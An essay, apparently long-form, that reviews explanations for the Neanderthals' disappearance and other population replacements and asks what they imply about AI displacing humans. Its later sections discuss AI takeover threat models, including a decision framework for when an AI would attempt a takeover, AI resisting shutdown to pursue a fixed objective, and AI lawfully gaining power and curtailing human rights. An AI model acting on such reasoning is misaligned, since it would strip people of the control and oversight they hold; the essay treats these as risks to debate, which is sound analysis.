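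Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred. Between 1% and 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, according to Shultz and colleagues. A man who lived in what is now Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back, though his people seem to have left few or no descendants among later Europeans.

### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation is that modern humans were cleverer or had better tools. *Living on the edge* (Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2019) also lists a more varied diet and wider social networks among the advantages researchers have proposed. Modern humans left more art and more complex tools in Europe, and their populations there grew denser. But Neanderthals made tar from birch bark and used it to glue points to their spears, which takes some planning. Kolodny and Feldman add that archaeologists can't tell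 the two groups apart by the tools they left in the Levant just before the replacement. They suggest that the burst of new tools and art in Europe may have resulted from modern humans' expansion and their contact with Neanderthals, in which case it can't have caused the replacement.

A wider social network could have helped modern humans even if individuals were no more capable than the people they replaced. A band with friends 200 kilometres away can ask for help in a bad winter, find partners for its young people and learn better ways to make clothes. This explanation resembles Henrich's for the loss of tools in Tasmania.

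Climate could have killed Neanderthals directly or broken up their habitat. But they had survived several ice ages, so the last one would have to have been worse in some way. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological sites with climate simulations to determine where Neanderthals and modern humans could each have lived. They found that the two groups used similar environments, and concluded that competition was a better explanation than climate. Shultz and colleagues argue that a change in climate that harmed Neanderthals but not modern humans would itself have given modern humans an advantage.

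Small populations can also die out without competition from outsiders. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthals who never competed with modern humans. Their numbers could still fall because inbreeding made children less healthy, because people struggled to find mates (an Allee effect), or because of bad luck, such as a generation with too few girls. According to the model, these factors might have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction.

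This explanation doesn't account well for the timing. If Neanderthals were equally likely to die out at any point in 400,000 years, the chance of their dying out in the 10,000 years after modern humans arrived is only one in 40. Their small numbers may have made them vulnerable, but modern humans probably had something to do with when they disappeared.

The evidence for inbreeding is also mixed. Ríos, Kivell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* that the abnormal bones of one group support a role for inbreeding. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) examined mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, and found that nearly all late Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus belonged to one lineage. According to Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*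 (2026), this lineage spread from southwestern France after about 65,000 years ago and replaced the others, probably because the groups further north had died in the cold. So one Neanderthal population had already replaced others, apparently without the involvement of modern humans. The survivors' genetic diversity was lowest about 42,000 years ago, shortly before Neanderthals died out.

But Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, found that late Neanderthals in Belgium and France were more diverse and better connected than those in Siberia. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, reports that the study covered 27 people who lived between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago, and that almost none had closely related parents. Both findings can be right, because mitochondrial DNA follows a single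 line of ancestors, and people who share a distant ancestor in that line need not be close relatives. Still, the new genomes make it unlikely that inbreeding wiped out the Neanderthals in that region. A prehistorian quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity* (2026) cautions that other regions may have been different.

### A survey of 216 specialists

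Specialists generally rate demographic factors above competition as causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance. For *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021), Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt asked 216 of them to rate how much various factors had contributed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Demographic factors averaged 3.41, environmental factors 3.08 and competition 2.40. The highest-rated single factor was the small size of the Neanderthal population, at 4.44.

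Leiden University's *Shift in scientific consensus about demise of Neanderthals* reports that most experts prefer a demographic explanation, but the paper itself gives average ratings, not the number of respondents who put demography first. The average for competition is low partly because few specialists thought modern humans had better bodies (1.51) or minds (2.19). They rated social advantages 3.19 on average, almost the same as climate (3.20) and slightly higher than inbreeding (3.12). They disagreed much more about competition and the environment than about demography.

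The respondents didn't have to choose between explanations, and the explanations are compatible, because a small population is also easier to outcompete. Only about 29% of the researchers whom Vaesen and colleagues emailed replied. They did so in 2020, before anyone had sequenced the new genomes from Belgium and France, so some might now rate inbreeding lower.

### How a small advantage adds up

Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals with an advantage too small for any archaeologist to see. Suppose that both live in the same region and that modern humans leave slightly more surviving children. If their advantage is s, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation:

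ratio after t generations = starting ratio × (1 + s)^t

For modern humans to go from 1% to 99% of the total population, this ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s) generations. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 23,100 |
| 2% | 464 | 11,600 |
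| 5% | 188 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 |

With a 1% advantage, modern humans would raise 202 children to adulthood for every 200 raised by the same number of Neanderthals. If the two populations overlapped for 12,000 years, an advantage of about 2% would have been enough to replace the Neanderthals. If they overlapped for only 2,600 to 5,400 years, modern humans would have needed an advantage of roughly 4% to 9%.

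The calculation is the same whether modern humans' advantage came from warmer clothes, shorter gaps between births or more helpful neighbours. It assumes that the advantage stayed constant and that everyone lived in one place. Across a continent, modern humans would also have had to travel, so the full replacement might have taken much longer than the change in each region.

A very large advantage for modern humans fits the record less well. Shultz and colleagues cite a genetic simulation in which Neanderthals were at most 63% as fit as modern humans because they had accumulated harmful mutations. At 63%, the replacement would take about 20 generations, or 500 years. That is much shorter than the lowest estimates of the overlap, so either the simulation overstates the harm or something slowed modern humans down.

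### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman show that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without having any advantage over them. In their model, the two populations' shares change only through chance and migration, a process called neutral drift.

In the model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at first. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over its territory. Species does not affect either choice. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa, with the same chance as any other band of taking over the vacant territory.

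Most of these newcomers fail. If Europe has 100 bands and one of them is modern, that band's descendants have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over the continent, and otherwise they die out. But when the last modern band in Europe disappears, another will eventually arrive from Africa, whereas no other Neanderthals exist to replace their last band. If 100 modern bands settle at different times, each with an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 500 bands, it is over 99%. Replacement is therefore certain in the long run if one-way migration continues steadily, however few people migrate.

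Such a replacement may take a very long time, because the waiting time grows roughly with the square of the number of bands. Assuming a Europe of 5,000 people in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman found that it could have happened within a 12,000-year overlap if a typical territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years.

They also considered migration in both directions, where either species could win. The larger population then has a more than proportional advantage, because it sends out more migrant bands and each one is more likely to take over the smaller population it enters. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe and the same proportion of each migrated, modern humans would be favoured by about four to one.

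Shultz and colleagues think drift, or chance alone, is a poor explanation. In their model, 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands stand in a line, and when a band dies out, a copy of one of its neighbours replaces it. If neither group has an advantage, modern humans win half the time. If their probability of winning each contest at the border rises from 0.50 to 0.52, they almost always win overall. Modern humans replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans (another group of early humans, in Asia) and older populations in Africa, and Shultz and colleagues put the probability of all three replacements happening by luck at one in eight.

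They also calculate that drift would have been too slow. For the replacement to finish within 10,000 years, bands in their model would have to die out every four years on average, before a child could grow up. This result depends heavily on the bands being lined up in single file, so that only the two at the border can compete. In Europe the two species could have met at many places at once. One in eight is also not a very low probability, and modern humans would have had better than even odds if they had started with a larger population.

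Shultz and colleagues' objection to one-way migration is more serious. If modern humans could settle in Europe but Neanderthals couldn't settle in Africa, modern humans may have had an advantage that is built into the model's starting conditions. Africa's larger population could explain why more people left it than entered it, but Shultz and colleagues suspect that a large difference in population itself reflects an advantage. They may be right, though a bigger and warmer continent could also support more people without making them better at surviving in Europe.

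### Did modern humans absorb the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals might also have disappeared by gradually becoming modern humans through interbreeding. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) describes many Neanderthal tribes of constant size. Every 50 to 150 years, a few modern humans join them and everyone interbreeds. Neither group has an advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the average tribe each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after j rounds is (1 − χ)^j.

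If modern humans joined Neanderthal tribes once a century and made up 2% of each tribe each time, the Neanderthal share of the tribes' ancestry would fall to half after about 3,400 years and to 0.5% after about 26,000. Amadei and colleagues find that newcomers making up between 0.8% and 8% of a tribe per round would produce almost complete genetic replacement over 10,000 to 30,000 years. They assume that the supply of modern humans never runs out and that the newcomers never have Neanderthal ancestry themselves.

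The DNA of late Neanderthals is hard to reconcile with this. In the 2% example, the average Neanderthal would have about 64% modern human DNA after 5,000 years. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues detected none in the Neanderthals of Belgium and France, who probably overlapped with modern humans for up to 500 generations, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. A Neanderthal from Vindija Cave in Croatia had about 2%, less than a Siberian Neanderthal who lived tens of thousands of years earlier.

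Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They suggest that interbreeding was uneven, and that the last people geneticists can still recognise as Neanderthals came from rare, isolated tribes. That is possible, but each further unmixed Neanderthal that geneticists identify makes it less likely.

Interbreeding seems to have left genetic traces mainly in modern humans. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* notes that early modern humans often had Neanderthal ancestors, while geneticists have found no clear sign of recent modern human ancestors in late Neanderthals. Modern humans may have absorbed some Neanderthals who joined their groups or whose children grew up there. The Neanderthal groups they left would show no genetic trace of this. But people today have so little Neanderthal DNA that the Neanderthals who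 joined were probably few compared with the modern humans they joined.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that archaeologists or geneticists could look for:

| Main cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| An advantage for modern humans | Once established in a region, modern humans gain ground steadily and rarely lose it |
| Neutral drift | A long overlap, in which each species gains territory and loses it again |
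| Absorption | Late Neanderthals with more and more modern DNA |
| Inbreeding | More closely related parents as the end approaches |
| Climate | Neanderthals disappearing in harsh periods, even where no modern humans had arrived |

Advantage and drift are the hardest explanations to separate. Excavators at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, have reported that modern humans lived there about 54,000 years ago and that Neanderthals later returned. Kolodny and Feldman's drift model predicts setbacks like this in some cases, while a strong advantage would make them unlikely. But the earliest modern humans in Europe may have been too few to last, or may have lacked an advantage that later arrivals had.

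Shultz and colleagues point out that drift should also have carried Neanderthals into Africa, where nobody has found their bones or tools. They add that Africans south of the Sahara have no Neanderthal DNA, but geneticists have since found a little. Much of it seems to have come from modern humans who moved back from Europe and Asia, so it doesn't show that Neanderthals lived in Africa.

It may be impossible to distinguish a small advantage from pure chance, because in a population of a few hundred or a few thousand, luck can outweigh an advantage of a fraction of a per cent. A modest advantage combined with larger numbers fits the record at least as well as either does alone. Dates from neighbouring sites would help, because they could show whether modern humans kept the territory they gained. Genomes from late Neanderthals in southern Europe and the Near East, where the two species may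 have mixed more, would also help.

Violence and disease are even harder to test as explanations. At Goyet in Belgium, somebody butchered and ate several Neanderthals, whose bones suggest they came from elsewhere, but nobody knows who did it. Many infections leave no mark on a skeleton, and 30% of the specialists Vaesen and colleagues surveyed answered "don't know" when asked about epidemics.

### The first farmers in Europe

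Farmers from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, were settling in Greece and the Balkans by about 6500 BC. Over the next 2,500 years, their descendants spread along the Danube into central Europe and along the Mediterranean coast to Spain, and eventually reached Britain. Archaeologists long debated whether farming spread because farmers moved or because hunter-gatherers copied their neighbours. Ancient DNA has mostly settled the question in favour of migration, because the first farmers in Germany and Hungary had almost entirely Anatolian ancestry.

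The farmers' advantage over hunter-gatherers is much easier to identify than any advantage modern humans had over Neanderthals. Crops feed far more people than the same area of forest, and farming women probably had children at shorter intervals. Farmers could therefore outnumber hunter-gatherers even though their skeletons suggest that they were often no healthier and lived no longer.

Early farmers in Europe mixed with hunter-gatherers, but slowly. The first farmers in central Europe had only a few per cent local hunter-gatherer ancestry, and by about 3000 BC this had risen to around a fifth or more in parts of Germany and Spain. At Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, people who lived largely on fish were still burying their dead in the same place as farmers some 2,000 years after farming arrived. Hunter-gatherers persisted for longer around the Baltic, where they adopted pottery while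 having little or no farmer ancestry. In Britain, by contrast, later populations had hardly any ancestry from local hunter-gatherers.

Plenty of evidence of violence survives, but most of it shows farmers killing other farmers. At Talheim in Germany, attackers killed 34 men, women and children in about 5000 BC, largely with the stone adzes that farmers used for woodworking. Farmers may also have killed hunter-gatherers, but those killings would have left less evidence because hunter-gatherers lived in smaller groups and left fewer graves.

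Disease is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. Farmers lived close to their animals and could have carried infections that hunter-gatherers had never been exposed to. In 2025, Martin Sikora and colleagues searched the DNA of more than 1,300 ancient people for germs. The earliest infections they found that spread from animals dated from about 4500 BC, when farmers had already settled much of Europe. Their method can't detect viruses that have no DNA, such as measles and influenza, so an earlier epidemic remains possible.

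### Britain after 2500 BC

The farmers who built Stonehenge were largely replaced soon after they raised its largest stones. In 2018, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues compared the DNA of people who lived in Britain before and after about 2450 BC, when a new style of pottery, the bell-shaped beaker, arrived from the continent. They estimated that newcomers accounted for about 90% of the island's ancestry within a few hundred years. Some of the newcomers' ancestry came from herders who had lived north of the Black Sea.

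A growth advantage alone is unlikely to explain this. If newcomers grew from 10% to 90% of the population over 400 years (16 generations), they would have needed an advantage of about 32% in every generation. More probably, people kept arriving, or the local population was already small. Archaeologists have found fewer signs of farming in Britain from the centuries before 2500 BC than from the period when farmers first settled there, which suggests that the population had fallen.

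The change may also look more sudden than it was. Many people in Britain cremated their dead in the centuries before the newcomers arrived, and some may have continued to do so afterward. Cremation destroys DNA, so geneticists mostly see people who were buried, many of whom were newcomers or their descendants. Some local families probably survived for generations without leaving skeletons to test. Even so, the later population descended mostly from newcomers, so the remaining locals must have had relatively few descendants.

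Beakers alone would have been misleading evidence of migration. Many people in Spain also used them, but Olalde and colleagues found that most of these people had local ancestry. The pottery had spread to Spain mainly through contact or imitation, whereas migrants who made it had brought it to Britain.

Nobody has found evidence of a conquest. Attackers killed and butchered at least 37 people at Charterhouse Warren in Somerset, but that was between about 2200 and 2000 BC, centuries after the newcomers had arrived. The male lines of the earlier farmers almost vanished. Newcomers may have killed local men or kept them from having families, or the loss may only reflect that most of the population, men and women alike, now descended from migrants.

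Plague is a possible cause, but the dates don't yet fit. The earliest known cases in Britain are from about 2000 BC, too late to have emptied the country before the newcomers arrived. But Frederik Seersholm and colleagues (2024) found plague in about 17% of 108 people from Scandinavian farming communities who lived around 3000 BC. To find out whether it had also reached Britain before the newcomers did, geneticists would need more unburnt skeletons from the centuries before 2500 BC, the period from which they have the fewest.

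## Do past replacements tell us what AI will do to humans?

Past replacements show that one population can displace another, sometimes without anyone planning it, but they don't show how likely AI is to displace humans. What is known about the Neanderthals, the favourite example of people who draw the comparison, fits a slow displacement at least as well as a contest of intelligence. These people usually imagine such a contest, in which humans lose to AI as other species lost to humans.

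The comparison is about whether humans collectively keep control and survive. It is not evidence about whether people will lose skills or stop making their own decisions, because neither gorillas nor Neanderthals delegated their work to humans.

### The second-species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a summary by a group that studies the future of AI, gives the reasoning roughly as follows:

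1. Humans control the world to a greater extent than other animals do, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appeared with cognitive abilities superior to ours, humans would therefore lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that "species".
4. So humans will lose control of the future, and it will lose most of its value.

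The second step needs a further claim about what AI would want, because a more capable species might leave humans alone, or might take over and govern well. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who named the argument, supplies one in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that there is a significant chance that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and that it will autonomously pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones and gain control of humanity's future as a result. He expects the conflict because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. That claim is about how companies train AI, and its truth doesn't depend on what happened to gorillas.

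Other writers rely more on comparisons with animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among more intelligent machines. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species, so people who build superhuman machines will have to retain power, forever, over something more powerful than they are. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom responded to the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", although they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would do this much better.

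In February 2023, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote a story about the Neanderthals. As Richard Coyne retells it, some Neanderthals invite a few modern humans to share their campfire, thinking they might learn something from these odd visitors. The visitors' descendants take the resources, win the fights and raise more children. Hoel adds that modern humans likely murdered all the Neanderthals.

In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec drew on another extinction to predict what robots would do to people. When a land bridge joined the Americas, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better bodies and brains soon eliminated nearly all of South America's marsupials. He expected robot industries in a completely free market to do the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. But South America's large pouched predators seem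 to have died out before the big northern cats arrived, and southern animals such as opossums and armadillos moved north and still live there. Moravec's argument is still the closest to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, because his robots don't need to hate or outwit anyone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the most modest claim for the comparison. In his 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, he reduces it to the premise that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, an example that prompts a judgment without proving it.

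### Possibility, base rate and mechanism

People use past replacements to prove that something is possible, to help estimate a base rate (how often it has happened in similar cases), or to model how it would happen. Each use needs different evidence.

One historical case is enough to show that something is possible. Farmers replaced Europe's foragers, so it is wrong to claim, as some people do, that a population can't lose its place to a more capable one, or that such a loss requires a plan. But this case doesn't show whether AI will become capable enough to replace humans, or whether it will have any use for what humans need.

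A base rate requires many cases, and it depends on which cases it includes. When there are few cases, one simple rule is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the proportion. The table applies this rule to three sets of cases.

| Cases counted | Permanent replacements | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans meeting Neanderthals, Denisovans and older populations in Africa | 3 of 3 | 80% |
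| The same three, counted as one expansion | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Humanity going through the farming and industrial revolutions | 0 of 2 | 25% |

None of these percentages is reliable. With so few cases, every estimate depends heavily on the two imaginary ones and on which real ones are counted. Counting the three encounters separately is also generous, because modern humans won every time, and whatever helped them in Europe may have helped them in Asia. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay about earlier technological revolutions, also discusses the difficulty of choosing cases, including whether to compare AI to a new technology or to the emergence of a smarter species. It includes the caveat that the differences between the cases could easily overwhelm any base rate.

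A precedent is more promising as a model of the mechanism, because even a single case can suggest what to look for. But the objections also have force here, because the model is useful only if the cause that operated then could operate again.

### Does the cleverer species win?

Among animals in general, intelligence doesn't predict dominance. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't obviously dominated them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that less intelligent species have even wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, plants spread and diversified so rapidly that they changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

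This refutes the general rule that cleverer species eliminate stupider ones, but most versions of the argument depend only on the narrower claim that humans owe their position to their cognitive abilities. Elephants and moths are no evidence against that claim. The Devonian case may even support concerns about AI, since the plants had no aims and did their damage by altering conditions that other species relied on.

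A related objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too vague a term. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but that gives it no power over people. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because humans allow it. Russell's reply works, but if humans can dominate chimpanzees while being worse at some mental tasks, then dominance depends on particular abilities, and the comparison with apes doesn't identify them.

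### Shared culture

Perhaps the outcome depends on accumulated culture rather than the ability of any individual. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes mainly from two things only humans have: symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. A human brain doesn't accomplish much on its own. Early humans had roughly our potential to learn physics, but nobody around them could teach it. So the great leap in power came between early humans and people today, as culture accumulated over thousands of years.

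Vinding concludes that AI can't repeat the leap, because a species can go from no science to some science only once, and everything afterwards is improvement. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Vinding also uses chess to question how far above humans AI could rise. On the standard rating scale, a beginner starts at around 300 and the best human rating ever is 2,882. By the estimates he cites, a perfect player would rate about 3,600, so the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner.

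The chess figures are less reassuring than they seem. By Vinding's own account, a player rated 700 points below an opponent gets about 1.5% of the wins. If companies or armies competed on those terms, the side with the "small" disadvantage would lose almost every time, even if it understood why.

The cultural basis of human power doesn't protect people much either if AI can join the culture. Unlike chimpanzees, AI systems learn from human books. Ngo expects them also to replicate and learn from one another, so interactions among many of them would matter during the transition to superintelligence. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) imagines AI eventually using human language and symbols to build its own culture. Vinding's argument is mainly aimed at the idea that one brilliant machine will suddenly leave everyone behind, and it is strong against that idea, though he says it is no case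 for complacency. It is much weaker against a gradual loss of human power. If people are powerful because of what they share, AI could displace them by doing more and more of the writing, teaching and inventing, without being cleverer than any particular person.

### Species that build their successors

People design AI systems, train them and decide which ones to release, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. Carlsmith notes that comparing AI to an alien invasion has the same weakness, because "we get to build the aliens". Our role in building AI is probably the most important difference between it and every earlier newcomer, and one could reasonably conclude that we can learn nothing about AI from the evolution of apes.

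The difference matters most to arguments that start from what most possible minds would want. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith offers an analogy he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but engineers can still build one because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, a designer who can select an AI's motives needn't worry about what most possible motives would lead to. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select them precisely enough.

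Russell thinks people can't keep control of AI if they continue to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can't write down everything they care about. Even without a survival instinct, such a machine would also resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its objective while off.

Design also protects people less when the designers are competing. A breeder can select gentle dogs, but if customers pay more for fierce ones, breeders of gentle dogs will sell fewer puppies. Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems relies on the same pressure. So even complete control over each system wouldn't give people control over which systems spread.

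### Resources and dependence

Richards and colleagues also object that AI and humans don't live in the same way. They write that one species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming, or by changing the environment. AI does none of these at present. People supply its energy, chips and buildings, and it can't maintain itself without them. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to recognise this and preserve humanity, since we are as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours.

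They accept that the position would change if people fully automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything else in the supply chain. But they think this would take a long time, particularly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and that each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

This is a good argument against a sudden extinction in the near future, but it is weaker as an argument about the longer term. Humans depend on plants but have still cleared a large part of the world's forests, because depending on something gives us reason to protect only as much of it as we need. Checkpoints are also useful only if people are willing to stop at them. A government that had automated its ports and power stations would have gained a great deal at each step and would lose a great deal by going back. Finally, the objection assumes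 that mutual benefit is stable, and the history of the horse gives us reason to doubt that.

### Would peace and trade protect people?

In Carlsmith's framework, an AI would attempt a takeover only if it preferred its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Its choice depends on how satisfied it would be without a takeover, how much it would gain from one, how strongly it objects to the actions required, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be.

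Suppose an AI with no scruples values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and peaceful trade at 60 (the numbers are invented). It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 60%. If better terms of trade raise the value of peace to 90, it will attempt one only if its chance is above 90%. But an AI that was 99% sure of success would turn down even an offer worth 95. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on takeover being this easy, and that the AI's choice is much less clear if takeover is harder.

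In the comments on his post, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that peace would usually be a better option than war, because war is expensive and wasteful, everyone else has a motive to resist a would-be conqueror, and the loser may be shut down. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead demand the right to sell its own labour and use its earnings to buy an enormous number of paperclips. Barnett also expects many AI systems with different aims, rather than a single AI facing a united humanity, so any war would more likely set some humans and AI systems against others. He added that almost no one else on Earth shares his values, and they haven't violently disempowered him.

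Erich Grunewald replied that nearly all of this had been true of Neanderthals. Violence against them was dangerous for modern humans, they had good reason to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided the risks. No single human was in charge, and modern humans probably fought one another too, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. He thought AI might likewise compete with people for land and energy if alignment proved very hard, and that the AI population might be much larger and grow faster. He didn't consider the analogy perfect or conclusive.

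In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. But he argued that one extinction doesn't establish that the more intelligent population will *by default* come to pursue goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless it shares the other's values. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak.

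Barnett's distinction is logically sound, because the Neanderthal case can show that replacement is possible but not how often it happens. But both sides of the exchange discussed whether fighting is worthwhile, and it isn't clear that fighting had much to do with the Neanderthals' disappearance. If modern humans replaced them mainly by having more surviving children, the losses a war would bring protected nobody, because no war was needed. Carlsmith's framework describes an agent choosing to take over, but a population can be replaced without any agent making that choice.

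Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, raised the corresponding worry about AI and thought Barnett's argument offered little comfort to anyone who fears a takeover, violent or not. He suggested that AI systems might lawfully gain nearly all the power, decide that humans use too many resources, and then reduce people's rights and numbers by legitimate means until a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Barnett replied that a peaceful transfer of wealth and power to AI wouldn't be very bad in itself. Archaeological evidence can't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

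### What the Neanderthal dispute changes

Bostrom's and Hoel's versions work best if modern humans prevailed because they were more intelligent. But few specialists give much weight to intelligence as an explanation, and nobody has shown that modern humans killed off the populations they replaced. The less the outcome depended on intelligence or violence, the less it resembles a defeat by superior minds.

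The replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans resembles a slow displacement. If modern humans had an advantage of 2% per generation, which would have been enough to replace Neanderthals over 12,000 years, a Neanderthal who lived to 50 would have seen the ratio of newcomers to her own people rise by only about 4%. She might never have noticed that her people were being replaced. An off switch would not have helped her, because there was no clear moment to use it.

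A small advantage in growth has a counterpart in an automated economy, where whoever reinvests most gradually owns most. Neutral drift needs only steady migration in one direction. Similarly, AI could take over most decisions without being better at them if institutions often handed decisions to AI and rarely took them back.

Suppose that each year people hand over 5% of the decisions they still control and never take any back. They would lose half of them after about 14 years and 95% after about 58. If each year they also took back 2% of the decisions AI controlled, their share would never fall below about 29%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a modest rate of reversal can change the outcome from nearly complete loss of control to lasting shared control.

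Humans could instead be absorbed, and some people hope that we will merge with AI rather than compete with it. Barnett suggested that this might be our best hope of surviving in the long run, "perhaps like the Neanderthals", and Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best case. Neanderthals did leave descendants, but no Neanderthal band, language or way of life survived. If a merger with AI followed the same pattern, people's descendants might do well while every institution that humans controlled disappeared.

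Of the explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, absorption looks most like what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since in both cases outsiders gradually fill the positions in a group until little of the original is left. But it also fits the DNA of late Neanderthals worst. The Neanderthals can therefore illustrate how a society might be absorbed, but they don't show that this has ever happened. The evidence is better for the explanations based on growth and numbers, so those comparisons are more useful.

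Even so, Neanderthals shared a continent with modern humans but never relied on them for food, work or advice. People have used horses as an example of one side depending on the other and then becoming unnecessary.

### Horses after the engine

*The Obsolescence of the Horse*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Matthew Lowenstein, describes nearly 6,000 years in which horses did better as human technology improved. People used them mainly for war and transport at first, for ploughing from the Middle Ages, and later in industry. Pessimists predicted several times that an invention would make horses redundant, and they were wrong each time.

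Canals and railways did not end the demand for horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Some observers therefore expected canals to need far fewer horses, but cheaper transport led people to ship more goods, and demand for horses held up. Steam trains did ruin some coach services. Of the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one was left by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

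Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses at almost everything. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from a peak of over 25 million in about 1920 to around 3 million by 1970. Lowenstein calls this a proof of concept that a relationship can benefit both sides for thousands of years and then stop benefiting one of them. So technology's long record of helping workers doesn't guarantee that it always will. The economist Wassily Leontief gave a similar warning in 1966, when he expected workers to suffer the same fate as horses, though so far they haven't.

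Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why this didn't save horses. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The farmer should therefore have the horse plough an acre and use the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. If hauling pays 20 cents a ton-mile (a price added here for illustration), the horse earns him $2 a day. If it costs $3 a day to keep, he is better off without it, even though it has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

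Feed also became cheaper as tractors spread. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline in horses but didn't stop it. Readers of the essay asked why not, and the most plausible answer was that tractors didn't reduce the cost of stables, vets or the farmer's time. One reader added that horses became less useful as people rebuilt the roads for cars. People might likewise become less useful in an office where 99% of their colleagues were AI systems.

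The discussion also produced a simple model in which people need equipment to work and investors can fund either that equipment or full automation. With standard assumptions, wages hold steady only if the technology that helps people work improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If automation improved by 10% a year, for example, the technology that helps people would have to improve by about 3.3%. Leontief's prediction could therefore have been wrong for a century and still come true later, or never come true, depending on these two rates, which policy could influence.

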